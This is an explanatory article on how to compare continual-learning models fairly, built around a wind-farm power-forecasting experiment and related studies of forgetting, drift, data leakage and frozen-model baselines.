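# Evaluating continual learners fairly: the three-phase streaming test, the frozen model and the full retrain

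## What is being compared when a model keeps learning?

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model goes on training after it has gone into use, on data that keep arriving. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning from data that change in character over time, where new learning should add to what the model already knew without overwriting it. More commonly, developers train a model once and leave its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) unchanged until a replacement is ready. Researchers usually test whether continued learning is worthwhile by comparing the updating model's errors on later data with those of models that learn differently or not at all.

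### A wind farm as a stream

A small example of the problem is a wind farm operator who wants to predict tomorrow's power output from a weather forecast. *CLeaR* (He and Sick, 2021) uses two years of records from ten European wind farms, with one sample per hour. The inputs are seven numbers from a day-ahead forecast (wind speed at 10 and at 100 metres, wind direction as two components, air pressure, temperature and humidity). The target is the farm's average output in that hour, as a fraction of rated capacity. The model can learn from an hour only once it is over, because the output has to be measured first.

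Data of this kind form a *stream*, in which samples arrive in time order and the model can learn from each one only after it arrives. He and Sick trained a model on the first 1,000 hours, let it update through the next 10,000, and scored it on 1,000 more. A thousand hours is about six weeks, so the model had been trained on only part of one season when it went into service.

Two things can change after that. One is the weather, as some combinations of wind, pressure and temperature become more frequent and others rarer. This is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. The other is what the farm produces in given weather. This is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of the target given the inputs. A change over time in either is *drift*. A change in P(X) alone is called "virtual drift", "data drift" or "covariate shift", and a change in P(Y|X) is called "real drift" or "concept drift".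 *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) sets out most of this vocabulary.

He and Sick have good evidence for the first kind. They split 10,000 hours of data from one farm into four successive blocks and project the seven weather features onto the two axes along which they vary most. From block to block, the centre of the points moves clockwise round a circle, as expected from the seasons. They also plot power against the first axis, find that the centre moves there too, and interpret this as a change in P(Y|X). This evidence is weaker because the plot shows weather and power jointly, so the centre would move with the weather even if the turbines always responded to the same weather in the same way.

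A clearer case of P(Y|X) drift comes from the turbine's own sensors. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study that supports maintenance decisions at the manufacturer Vestas, examined three blade-load sensors on one turbine. Two behaved consistently from year to year, but the third's relation to the turbine's power output changed from 2021 because of a recalibration. For a forecaster that uses that sensor as an input, the same reading would now correspond to a different amount of power. Damage and ageing can cause the same kind of drift more slowly.

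If only the weather has changed, everything the model learned about January is still true and will be useful next January, but if the turbines have changed, some of it is now false. In operation it is hard to tell which has happened. In *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, the successor to the 2021 work, He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026) track one network's error in reconstructing the weather inputs after compressing them, and another's error in predicting the measured power. They take the first as a sign of input drift and the second as a sign of a changed relation. The two can't be cleanly separated this way, because a forecaster will also make errors in weather that was absent from its training data, even if the turbines haven't changed.

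There is some disagreement about what counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for change that nobody could have foreseen, and treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. By that definition, much of what happens at the wind farm isn't drift. The distinction makes little difference for a model with six weeks of data, so drift here means any change over time, including seasons. Drift doesn't necessarily make an old model worse. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between real drift and a model's loss rather vague and dependent on the type of model and the set-up.

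### Forgetting

The obvious response to drift is to train the model a bit more on the new data. This can cause *forgetting*, a rise in error on earlier data after the model has learned from later data. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), weights that mattered for an earlier task change to suit the later one, and the model loses the earlier ability.

McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks lost an old task drastically after even a little training on a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The network has room for both tasks, because it can learn both when their samples are interleaved. In the wind-farm experiment, plain further training on new data raised the squared error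 on the first 1,000 hours by 355 per cent on average.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the model is for. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated on news from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10 per cent on the two new years and rose by 5 per cent on the earlier ones. If all the years count equally, the update made the model worse. Someone who only wants to process this week's news would gladly accept worse predictions on the older news.

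Researchers call the general form of this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping what the model has learned and plasticity means being able to learn more. A model can fail at either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes both forgetting and a loss of plasticity, in which changes accumulated during earlier training make a network less and less able to adapt. It also describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training on a new task begins and then partly recovers, so a test at the end of each task misses the drop.

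### Four models

Comparisons of continual learners tend to use the same four models. Ideally, these share one architecture and differ only in their training data, the order of that data and their starting weights.

| Model | Starting weights | Training data | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Random | The early (warm-up) data only | One round of training, then none |
| Naive fine-tuning | The frozen model's, then its own after each update | New data only at each update | In blocks, as the data arrive |
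| Continual learner | The same as for naive fine-tuning | The new data, plus whatever its method retains of the past | In blocks, as the data arrive |
| Full retrain | Random | Warm-up and later data in one pool | All together, in mixed order |

Many papers call the frozen model the lower bound and the full retrain, or "joint training", the upper bound, though neither is strictly a bound. "The lower bound" may also mean different models in different papers. For example, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses naive sequential training as its lower target.

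Hess and colleagues also test a hybrid that trains at every stage on all the data so far but starts from the existing weights (usually called a "warm start"). This separates the effect of having the old data from the effect of starting afresh. On image data, the hybrid did better than an ensemble that kept a copy of the network from every stage and so could not forget anything. Forgetting therefore accounts for only part of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training, and Hess and colleagues attribute the rest to never having trained on data from different stages together.

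What separates the continual learner from naive fine-tuning is some protection for old knowledge, and the two main families of method supply it differently. Weight penalties add a charge to the training loss for moving weights that mattered before. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC) the loss at each update is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

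where θ* holds the weights after the previous update, F estimates how much each weight mattered to the earlier data, and λ sets the strength of the charge. The original method kept a separate F for every past task. *Online EWC*, which Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Progress & Compress*, keeps a single running total and multiplies it by a factor γ below 1 before adding the newest estimate, so that old constraints fade gradually.

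*Replay* instead mixes old samples with new ones in each update. The old samples may be stored data or imitations generated by a second network. García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, note that stored samples take up memory and can be unacceptable where privacy is critical, while weight penalties need no stored samples but often retain less of what the network learned earlier when tasks differ a lot.

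Both families face the dilemma. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the EWC work, under its original title, on altered images of handwritten digits. They found that EWC forgot much less than naive training but learned new tasks slightly less well. A 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 95 generators, consumers and residual loads on a regional grid. After all the updates, the error on the earliest data had risen by about 34 per cent with generated replay and by about 206 per cent with Online EWC. Yet Online EWC had the lower average error on the final month, which no model had trained on (0.140 against 0.152). The difference is small beside the spread across the 95 series (a standard deviation of about 0.08), so it is only weak evidence that Online EWC forecasts better. Still, Online EWC forecast the final month no worse than generated replay did, despite forgetting far more.

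### Why not simply retrain?

If the old data are still available, the alternative is to discard the model and train a new one on everything. This has been the usual practice in industry, as Verwimp and colleagues reported in 2023. Van de Ven and colleagues made the same point in 2024, noting that practitioners retrain from scratch even though it takes a lot of computing. One good reason is that a fixed schedule is predictable. *When to Retrain* (2026) finds this motive in industrial reports, along with pipelines that take hours or days to deliver a new model. *Machine Learning Q and AI* also points out that standard implementations of tree-based methods such as random forests don't allow fine-tuning, which leaves little choice but to retrain.

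Retraining large models from scratch as often as new data require has become hard to afford. *GenPage* (2026), which describes the system that builds Netflix's homepage, calls daily retraining from scratch prohibitively expensive. Netflix instead continues each day from the previous day's weights, training on the latest data mixed with a sample of older data (replay), and runs a large training pass over a long history less often. Snap likewise trains its existing models further each week on newly completed experiments, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025).

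In other cases, the data make full retraining impractical. He and Sick mention past data that are private, were never recorded, or are too cumbersome to train on again. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), a study of Bosch machines covering 25 product configurations over five years, reports that high-volume manufacturing produces too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly.

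Verwimp and colleagues are sceptical of some of this. They cite an estimate that storing ImageNet, a standard collection of images, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs about $500. Deleting data doesn't guarantee privacy either, since an attacker can sometimes recover training data from the finished model. They think computing cost is more often the real constraint, but of 77 continual-learning papers from four major conferences, all but three limited how many samples a method could store, and more than half never mentioned computing cost.

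The wind farm is a slightly odd example by this standard. Its 11,000 hours of training data fit in a table with eight columns, so retraining a small network on them takes little compute. Updating the model instead makes sense only if the data are private or missing, or if the farm is a stand-in for something much larger.

### What a fair comparison requires

A difference in score should come from the method, not from an advantage in data, tuning, compute or timing, but this rule is easy to break. *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation* (Fujimoto and Nishi, 2026) varied the amount of training before deployment from 1,000 to 20,000 steps for six combinations of dataset and forecasting model. The measured benefit of updating, meaning the fall in error relative to the frozen model, changed by between 3.0 and 18.8 percentage points. An undertrained frozen model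 is easy to beat because the measured benefit then includes gains from finishing its basic training.

Tuning can make a comparison misleading in the same way. Fujimoto and Nishi also compared two optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes) for updating the model. When both used the same default step size, Adam could look less robust than the older method, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Adam won 310 of 360 comparisons once each optimizer's step size was tuned on data from before the drift.

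The details of a method can hide unequal access to data. One replay variant in He and colleagues' study draws a fixed number of old samples at each update, but it draws them from all the data up to the previous update. This requires keeping the whole archive, and an organisation with the whole archive could have retrained. A model also should not be scored on an hour if it has already trained on the measured output for that hour.

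A fair test can't treat all four models identically, because the frozen model and the full retrain differ from the continual learner by design. The frozen model lacks the later data, so the learner's lead over it reflects both how much those data helped and how well the method used them. The gap between the learner and the full retrain combines the effects of access to old data, training order and starting weights. Only naive fine-tuning and the continual learner start from the same weights and follow the same stream, so the difference between them is the cleanest measure of what the protection against forgetting adds. Even there, a replay method trains on more samples at each update, so a careful comparison gives naive fine-tuning the same number of training steps.

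## How are the warm-up, update and evaluation phases run?

He and Sick's 2021 experiment is small enough to follow from start to finish, and other researchers still use its design. The table shows the dates each of its three phases covers.

| Phase | Hours of the record | Dates, if the record began on 1 January | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1–1,000 | 1 January to 11 February | The models train for the first time |
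| Update | 1,001–11,000 | 11 February to 4 April of the next year | The models forecast, receive the measured values and may go on learning |
| Evaluation | 11,001–12,000 | 4 April to 15 May | The models forecast and nobody trains them |

The dates only illustrate how the phases fall within a year. Real records have gaps, so the phases would take somewhat longer than in the table.

### Two kinds of data

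He and Sick ran the experiment on artificial data first. These consist of seven series, each the sum of a daily and a yearly component. Each component is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance rise and fall together:

$$x(t) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(A_m\, s(t),\; A_v\, s(t)\big), \qquad s(t) = \left|\sin\frac{\pi (t+p)}{T}\right|$$

Here t is the hour, T is 24 for the daily component and 8,760 for the yearly one, p is a small random shift, and the two constants A set the size of the swings. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses the seven numbers into fewer and then reconstructs the originals as closely as it can. It has no separate target to predict, so drift can occur only in the inputs.

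In the artificial data, s(t) for the yearly component climbs from zero to about 35 per cent of its peak during the warm-up phase, and lies between about 72 and 92 per cent of its peak during the evaluation phase. A model that stopped learning after warm-up would have trained on no data similar to the evaluation data, while a model that kept learning would have trained on the same part of the curve a year earlier.

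The second dataset covers ten European wind farms. He and Sick deleted every stretch of more than 24 hours in which a farm produced no power, reasoning that an operator would handle such exceptions by hand. The scores therefore apply to running farms, and the task is easier than the real one. A forecaster in service doesn't know that a farm is about to shut down for two days, and its forecasts for those hours would be badly wrong.

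### The update loop

The wind-power model has two parts. An autoencoder compresses the seven weather numbers into four or five, and a second network, the predictor, turns these into a power forecast. Each part has its own error, threshold and storage. For the predictor, the loop in the update phase runs as follows:

1. The model forecasts an hour's power output from the weather forecast.
2. When the measured output arrives, the software computes the squared error and compares it with a threshold.
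3. A sample with an error above the threshold goes into a "novelty" buffer, which holds 512 or 1,024 samples. Any other sample goes into a "familiarity" buffer, which has no size limit.
4. When the novelty buffer is full, the network trains on its contents.
5. The software tests the updated network on the familiarity buffer, to see how much it has kept of what it could already do.
6. The software resets the threshold, empties both buffers and returns to the first step.

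The threshold is a fixed factor α times the network's mean squared error after its latest training, which the software estimates on both buffers. With a smaller α, more samples count as novel and the network updates more often. For the wind farms, He and Sick set α to 0.75, so a sample counts as novel even if its squared error is a little below average. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with constant spread, about 39 per cent of samples would exceed this threshold without any drift. A buffer of 512 would then fill about every eight weeks, so some updates would happen even without drift, though drift makes the buffer fill faster.

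The learner trains only on the hours it forecast badly. Samples from the familiarity buffer never enter the training loss, though the Online EWC version uses them as a check and to estimate which weights matter. The novelty buffer will usually be partly full when the update phase ends, and the network never trains on the samples left in it. With a buffer of 1,024 and no drift, the rough calculation above allows for more than three months between updates, so a learner could enter the evaluation phase without having trained on anything from the preceding season, while the full retrain has trained on all of it. It would help if every study of this kind reported the hour of the last update.

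The procedure also takes no action if the check in step 5 goes badly. He and Sick call the handling of a poor update an open question. A later research proposal, *Adaptive Explainable Continual Learning Framework for Regression Problems* (He, 2021), suggests that experts could monitor the updates and return to the previous version of the model when an update fails.

The settings of this loop strongly affect the results. On the artificial data, He and Sick tried eight novelty-buffer sizes from 400 to 1,800 and seven values of α from 0.5 to 1.4. They ran each of the 56 combinations 20 times with Online EWC, for a total of 1,120 runs, and ran 20 full retrains for comparison. In the evaluation phase, 360 runs (32 per cent) had a lower error than the best full retrain, and 455 (41 per cent) had a higher error than the worst. The first group averaged 10.2 updates and the second 6.9.

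Frequent updates sometimes increased the error on the warm-up data. Of the 174 runs in which it rose by more than a tenth, 172 had a buffer of 1,000 samples or fewer. He and Sick suspect the decay factor in Online EWC, which slightly weakens the protection of old knowledge at every update. Depending on the buffer size and α, the same method on the same data could look better than full retraining or clearly worse. This is a strong reason to fix such settings before looking at the evaluation data.

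### The four models

He and Sick compared all four kinds of model on the wind farms and gave three of them letters.

- **A** is the frozen model.
- **B** is naive fine-tuning. At each update, training stops once the loss has failed to fall for 30 passes through the data, and the software keeps the best version.
- **C** is the continual learner. It uses Online EWC and trains for a set number of passes, without the stopping rule.
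- The **baseline** is the full retrain, on 11,000 hours. It has the same structure as the others and trains with dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training, here a fifth of them) to prevent overfitting.

Because B and C have different stopping rules, the difference between their scores isn't purely the effect of the penalty.

### Three measures

All three measures use the models as they stand at the end of the update phase.

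*Fitting error* is the final model's mean squared error over the 11,000 hours of the warm-up and update phases. A model that has adapted only to the latest weeks will have a high fitting error.

*Prediction error* is the mean squared error over the 1,000 hours of the evaluation phase, which no model has trained on.

*Forgetting ratio* is the relative rise in error on the warm-up data:

$$\text{forgetting ratio} = \frac{\max(0,\; L_2 - L_1)}{L_1}$$

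L₁ is the mean squared error on the 1,000 warm-up hours at the end of the warm-up phase, and L₂ is the error on the same hours at the end of the update phase. A ratio of 0 means the model does no worse on those hours than before, and a ratio of 1 means its error has doubled.

The forgetting ratio can't fall below zero, so it doesn't distinguish a model that kept its old ability from one whose later training improved it. L₁ is an error on data the network has just trained on, so a model that memorised its warm-up data will have a tiny L₁ and a large ratio. He and colleagues warn about this in their 2026 study, where an Online EWC autoencoder had an average ratio of 91, which they attribute partly to a warm-up error of only about 0.005. They also compute the ratio from root mean squared errors, while the 2021 version uses squared errors. If a model's squared error doubles, the 2021 formula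 gives 1 and the 2026 formula gives 0.41, so the two studies' ratios aren't directly comparable.

The ratio also depends on the network. He and Sick report it separately for the autoencoder, which reconstructs weather, and the predictor, which forecasts power. García-Santaclara and colleagues, who applied their own method to the same ten farms, mistook the autoencoder's figures for those of a different power-forecasting model. They report that their method forgot less than every CLeaR version at nine of the ten farms. The exception comes from a weather-reconstruction figure, and on power forecasts alone their method forgot less at all ten.

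None of these measures covers the forecasts that an operator would have received during the update phase. Fitting error comes from applying the final model in hindsight to hours it may have trained on. The forecasts from step 1 of the loop, made before the true values were available, don't count towards any score. For the wind farms, that leaves out the first 14 months of service, when a model with six weeks of training is likely to be at its worst. Scoring these forecasts would take almost no extra computation, because the loop already computes their errors.

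### The results

The power forecasting results below are averages over the ten farms. Errors are in hundredths, on a scale where 1 is the farm's rated capacity.

| Model | Fitting error | Prediction error | Forgetting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: frozen | 5.138 | 4.115 | – |
| B: naive fine-tuning | 5.442 | 3.725 | 3.550 |
| C: Online EWC | 2.829 | 2.177 | 1.161 |
| Baseline: full retrain | 3.190 | 1.717 | – |

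Taking the square root of the squared prediction errors puts them in the same units as the output, which makes them easier to picture. The results are about 20 per cent of rated capacity for the frozen model, 19 per cent for naive fine-tuning, 15 per cent for Online EWC and 13 per cent for the full retrain.

Online EWC cut the squared prediction error by 47 per cent relative to the frozen model, about four fifths of the improvement that the full retrain achieved, though the models don't rank in the same order at every farm. Naive fine-tuning cut it by only about 9 per cent. It also fitted the 11,000 earlier hours worse than the frozen model did, despite having trained on some of them. This is consistent with He and Sick's explanation that naive fine-tuning adapts the model to the newest conditions at the expense of the others. Online EWC forgot much less, but its error on the warm-up hours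 still more than doubled on average.

In the table, Online EWC has a lower fitting error than the full retrain, even though the full retrain trained on all of those hours together. This suggests that the full retrain could have fitted its own data better.

García-Santaclara and colleagues later ran their own method, which generates imitation samples for replay, through the same three phases. They report that it had a lower prediction error than A, B and C at seven of the ten farms. Its average error across the ten farms is 1.87 hundredths, which is between Online EWC and the full retrain. They did not include the full retrain in their comparison.

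However, the results vary widely from farm to farm. At one farm their error was about a tenth of Online EWC's, and at another it was about seven times as high. The learning method is only one possible cause, because the figures they list for A, B and C match those of the 2021 paper and their own network has a different architecture. Data preparation is another, since a small change in how outages are removed shifts every later sample and moves the boundaries of all three phases. The University of Kassel now provides the wind-farm data on request by email, so a study that publishes the exact timestamps of its phases would save others from having to guess them.

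### Where to divide the stream

The most basic rule is to split the data by time. In ordinary machine learning, researchers often set aside a random part of the data for testing. In a stream, a random split puts test samples between training samples, so the test no longer measures how well the model performs on future data.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, measured the effect on photographs. (Their benchmark is unrelated to He and Sick's framework, despite the name.) They sorted pictures uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 into successive periods and trained models to recognise the same 11 classes in each. They tested every model on held-out pictures from the period it had just trained on and on pictures from the next period. Every method they tried was less accurate on the next period, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. With one method, a model trained on the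 earliest period was about 90 per cent accurate on that period and 82 per cent on the last one.

The problem is probably worse for hourly weather data than for photographs. The wind at three o'clock is usually close to the wind at two o'clock, so a model trained on one has already trained on something very similar to the other.

Lin and colleagues propose a schedule in which each new period first serves as the test set and then becomes training data. With ten labelled periods, this gives nine tests on unseen future data, and they average the results. He and Sick have only one such test. But the schedule leaves no held-out data from earlier periods, so forgetting can't be measured on samples the model hasn't trained on. The forgetting ratio in the wind-farm experiment has the same limitation. An experimenter who wants to measure forgetting could set aside a few whole weeks of early data, although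 a six-week warm-up leaves little to spare.

**The update phase should cover a full cycle of the data.** He and Sick chose 10,000 hours because a year has 8,760, so the learner would encounter every season before its final test. If the update phase had lasted only six months, the final test would have included a season that no model, not even the full retrain, had trained on. The test would have measured extrapolation rather than whether a model can accumulate knowledge without losing it.

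One yearly cycle is only a minimum, since data from a single spring can't show whether the next will be windier. Two years of records don't allow much more than one cycle.

The length of the warm-up phase depends more on what the experiment is meant to represent. In a guideline for the wind-power industry, *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 2*, Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner (2019) advise giving forecasters at least 12 months of past data where seasons differ a lot, and consider three to six months workable elsewhere. He and Sick deliberately used far less, six weeks, to imitate a project that can't wait for more data. Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner also recommend that a trial supply about as much history as the real application will have, since some methods gain more from long records than others. By that standard, a six-week warm-up is reasonable for a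 newly built farm but too short for one that has been running for ten years.

**Scaling constants should come from the warm-up data only.** Networks train more easily when all inputs have a similar range, so He and Sick rescaled each weather feature to lie between 0 and 1. The usual way is to subtract the minimum and divide by the range. If the minimum and maximum come from the whole record, the warm-up model indirectly receives information about weather after the warm-up period.

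Suppose that temperatures during warm-up lay between −8 and 12 °C. Scaling with constants from the warm-up data turns a later day at 30 °C into (30 + 8) / 20 = 1.9, far outside the 0 to 1 range the network was trained on. The same thing would happen in service, so it belongs in the test. A drifting stream may require updates to the scaling constants as well. In a comparison, these updates count as part of the continual learner's method, and the frozen model should keep its original constants. The target doesn't have this problem because it can be scaled by the wind farm's rated capacity, which is known before the farm produces any power.

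The evaluation data must also not be used to make any choices. On the wind-farm data, He and Sick searched over up to 48 combinations of settings for Online EWC, covering buffer size, dropout, the size of the compressed representation and the strength and decay of the penalty. They list the options but don't state which data they used to choose between them. If they used the evaluation hours, the reported prediction error of Online EWC is too low, and the spread of results on the artificial data shows that the effect could be large.

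He and colleagues say in the 2026 study that they chose the network's architecture on a held-out fifth of the warm-up data and the update settings by the error on the update data, without using the final month for either choice. The fitting errors in that study look better than they should because they used the same errors to choose the settings and to report the results, but the prediction errors don't have this problem.

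Finally, all models should forecast the same hours. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend fixing the start and end dates in advance for every participant. If one participant's forecast for a period is missing, they advise dropping that period for everyone. Otherwise, gaps during difficult weather could improve a model's average.

### Six weeks of one season

The weakest part of the wind-farm design is its short evaluation phase. The thousand samples aren't independent, because weather typically stays correlated for three or four days. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 3*, combine this correlation with the common rule of thumb that a statistical comparison needs about 30 independent samples, and conclude that a continuous evaluation should last 90 to 120 days. The 1,000 hours in the 2021 experiment are about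 42 days, or 10 to 14 independent spells of weather, so a single unusual storm could noticeably change the result for a farm. Averaging over ten farms in different parts of Europe helps to the extent that their weather differs.

Recording data more often doesn't solve this. The 2026 study has 3,000 samples in its evaluation phase, three times as many as in 2021, but they're 15 minutes apart and cover only 31 days. Its 95 series all come from an area of about 83 square kilometres and share one weather forecast, so they add little independent evidence about how the models cope with different weather.

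The season of the evaluation data matters as well as its length. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend that the sample include both high-wind and low-wind seasons, or at least the conditions that matter most to the user. A plot by He and Sick suggests why. It shows each final model's error for one farm in twelve successive blocks of 1,000 hours. The errors begin to rise at around hour 5,000 and return to their original level by the end. An evaluation phase in the middle of that period would have given higher errors, and perhaps different gaps between the models.

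The timing of the evaluation phase also affects what the comparison measures. The evaluation hours, 11,001 to 12,000, fall at the same time of year as hours 2,241 to 3,240 of the update phase. The learners and the full retrain had therefore already received data from that season, but the frozen model, whose training ended at hour 1,000, had not. Much of the frozen model's disadvantage may come from never having trained on spring weather, and the experiment can't separate this from any benefit of tracking real changes in the turbines. If the evaluation phase had started about 50 days earlier, at hour 9,761, it would have fallen just after the season of the warm-up data, and the frozen model might have done considerably better.

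The experiment used 12,000 of the roughly 17,500 hours in the two years of data. Without changing the warm-up or update phase, He and Sick could have evaluated the models on up to about 6,500 hours (roughly nine months), less any they removed as outages. That is long enough to report the error month by month and show whether the ranking of the four models holds from spring to winter.

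## What does the frozen model show, and is it really a lower bound?

Including the frozen model in a comparison takes almost no extra work. After warm-up, the experimenter saves a copy of the weights and uses it to forecast every later hour without further training. Its error on the evaluation data is the error without updates, so updating helps only if the updated model has a lower error on the same hours.

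### Why one model's error isn't enough

An updated model's error can fall for reasons unrelated to the updates. At the wind farm for which He and Sick plotted errors over time, the frozen model's error rose and then fell along with those of the other models. An operator who saw only the updated model's curve could easily have credited the drop to the updates.

The frozen model's error is just as hard to interpret alone. In the regional-grid study by He and colleagues, the frozen power forecaster had an average error of 0.037 on held-out warm-up data and 0.165 in the final month. This fourfold rise is weaker evidence for updating than it looks, because the full retrain, which had trained on data right up to the final month, still had an error of 0.142 there. Retraining therefore removed less than a fifth of the rise. The final month may have been hard to forecast, and the warm-up figure may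 be too optimistic because the held-out data came from the same 104 days as the training data.

The usual summary of the comparison is the *adaptation benefit*:

$$\text{adaptation benefit} = \frac{E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{updated}}}{E_{\text{frozen}}} \times 100\%$$

The size of the benefit from updating depends on the error measure. On the regional grid, the root mean squared error is 0.165 for the frozen model and 0.140 for Online EWC, a benefit of 15 per cent. Squaring the errors first gives roughly 28 per cent, which is fairer to compare with the 47 per cent from the 2021 wind farms. The benefit is calculated as a fraction of the frozen model's error, so a worse frozen model makes it larger even if the updated model has not improved.

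### Why it isn't a bound

He and Sick describe their frozen model as a lower bound on performance, which implies that an updated model should do at least as well. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, because an update lowers the loss on the data it trains on, and the model is evaluated on different data.

A small example makes the point. Suppose a model has to estimate one number from noisy measurements with variance σ². During warm-up it averages n measurements. The true value then shifts by d, and an updated model replaces its estimate with the average of m new measurements. The expected squared errors of the two estimates are

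$$\text{frozen: } d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{updated: } \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The update does harm whenever d² is smaller than σ²(1/m − 1/n). With 1,000 warm-up measurements and 100 new ones, the shift has to exceed about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation for the update to help. Below that, the update replaces a slightly outdated estimate with a noisier one.

Drift that reverses can also make an update harmful, even with plenty of data. A model trained on winter data and then updated on summer data may do worse when winter returns than a copy that was not updated. The frozen model would be a true lower bound only for a learner that could identify in advance which updates would help and skip the rest.

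The wind-farm results include several such cases. The table shows prediction errors, in hundredths, for six of the ten farms, but the averages cover all ten.

| Farm | Frozen model | Naive fine-tuning | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.945 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 2.370 | 5.369 | 1.208 |
| 4 | 2.124 | 1.643 | 2.223 |
| 5 | 13.864 | 5.672 | 5.560 |
| 9 | 2.544 | 4.562 | 1.808 |
| 10 | 1.383 | 3.009 | 0.741 |
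| Average of all ten | 4.115 | 3.725 | 2.177 |
| Average without farm 5 | 3.031 | 3.508 | 1.801 |

Naive fine-tuning was worse than the frozen model at four farms and had more than double its error at two of them. Its 9 per cent average benefit comes entirely from farm 5, where the frozen model was exceptionally poor. Across the other nine farms, naive fine-tuning's average error was 16 per cent higher than the frozen model's. Online EWC's benefit is much more robust, at 41 per cent even without farm 5. It did worse than the frozen model only at farm 4, by about 5 per cent, a small difference for a test that covers six weeks of weather.

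García-Santaclara and colleagues also describe the frozen model as a lower bound, yet their method had a higher error than the frozen model at farms 2, 7 and 10. At farm 2 the error was nearly five times as high (0.0357 against 0.0074). The frozen figures come from He and Sick's older network, so the updates may have raised the error, or the new network may already have been worse at that farm after warm-up. Testing a copy of the new network frozen after warm-up would have shown which explanation was right.

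The regional-grid study calls its frozen model an "empirical lower" reference, which is more careful than calling it a lower bound. One of its updated autoencoders had a slightly higher average error than the frozen model in the final month (0.208 against 0.203).

### Published methods against their own frozen models

*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. They examined four published methods for *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a deployed model, or a small add-on around it, as new data arrive. They ran each method's released code on five public datasets, let it learn from a true value only after that value would have existed, and compared it with its own frozen starting model. The forecasting network was always PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments.

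The table gives mean squared errors on standardized data for two of the five datasets. ETTm1 records the load and temperature of an electricity transformer every 15 minutes, and Electricity contains 321 series.

| Model | ETTm1 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.524 | 4.755 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 4.807 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 5.525 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 6.622 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 5.456 |
| Repeating the value from a day earlier | 0.963 | 6.456 |

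On ETTm1, all four methods improved on the frozen model, and DynaTTA's error was 60 per cent lower. On Electricity, all four were significantly worse than the frozen model, with PETSA worse by 39 per cent. Across the four datasets other than ETTm1, the largest significant improvement by any published method was half a per cent.

In the last row, TAFAS and PETSA beat the frozen model on ETTm1 but lost to a rule that copies yesterday's value. A method can therefore have a positive adaptation benefit and still be useless, so Fentazi and colleagues recommend including such simple rules in the same table as the frozen model.

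Other work has found similar failures in methods that adapt without receiving the true answers. *RDumb* (2023) found that each method it tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted, in at least some settings. Simply resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals did better than all of them. In a review of this literature, *Severe but Harmless* (2026) describes adaptation on time series as "an empirical question rather than a guaranteed repair".

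The success of periodic resets suggests that a system could also keep the frozen model as a fallback. One corrector in the audit by Fentazi and colleagues blends its own forecast with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller recent errors. On a dataset with heavy drift, long delays in the true values made most of the other methods significantly worse than the frozen model, but this corrector shifted back towards the frozen forecast and did about as well. A fallback like this makes the frozen model's performance an approximate lower bound for the system. The bound isn't exact because the weights depend on past errors and can lag behind a sudden change.

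### Two meanings of "lower bound"

In image classification research, "lower bound" often refers to a model other than the frozen one. In *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation*, Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ten classes of images, two classes at a time, and called naive fine-tuning their lower bound and joint training their upper bound.

The choice makes sense there, because both references score so low that it hardly matters which one is called the lower bound. The score is the average accuracy on all ten classes, and a network frozen after the first pair has never trained on the other eight, so it can get at most 20 per cent right. Naive fine-tuning tends to end up recognising little beyond the last pair, which gives a similar score.

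In a forecasting stream the target stays the same, and a frozen model can still be quite good. At wind farm 3, a method with an error of 0.04 would beat naive fine-tuning (0.054) but lose badly to the frozen model (0.024). A paper could truthfully describe that method as above the lower bound if the bound is naive fine-tuning, or below it if the bound is the frozen model.

It is best to run both and to call them by what they do. The frozen model needs no additional training, and naive fine-tuning needs one additional training run over the stream. Together they distinguish four outcomes:

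| The continual learner beats | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both | Updating helps, and so does the protection against forgetting |
| The frozen model only | Updating helps, but the protection gets in the way |
| Naive fine-tuning only | The protection limits the damage, but leaving the model alone would have been better |
| Neither | The method has no advantage on this stream |

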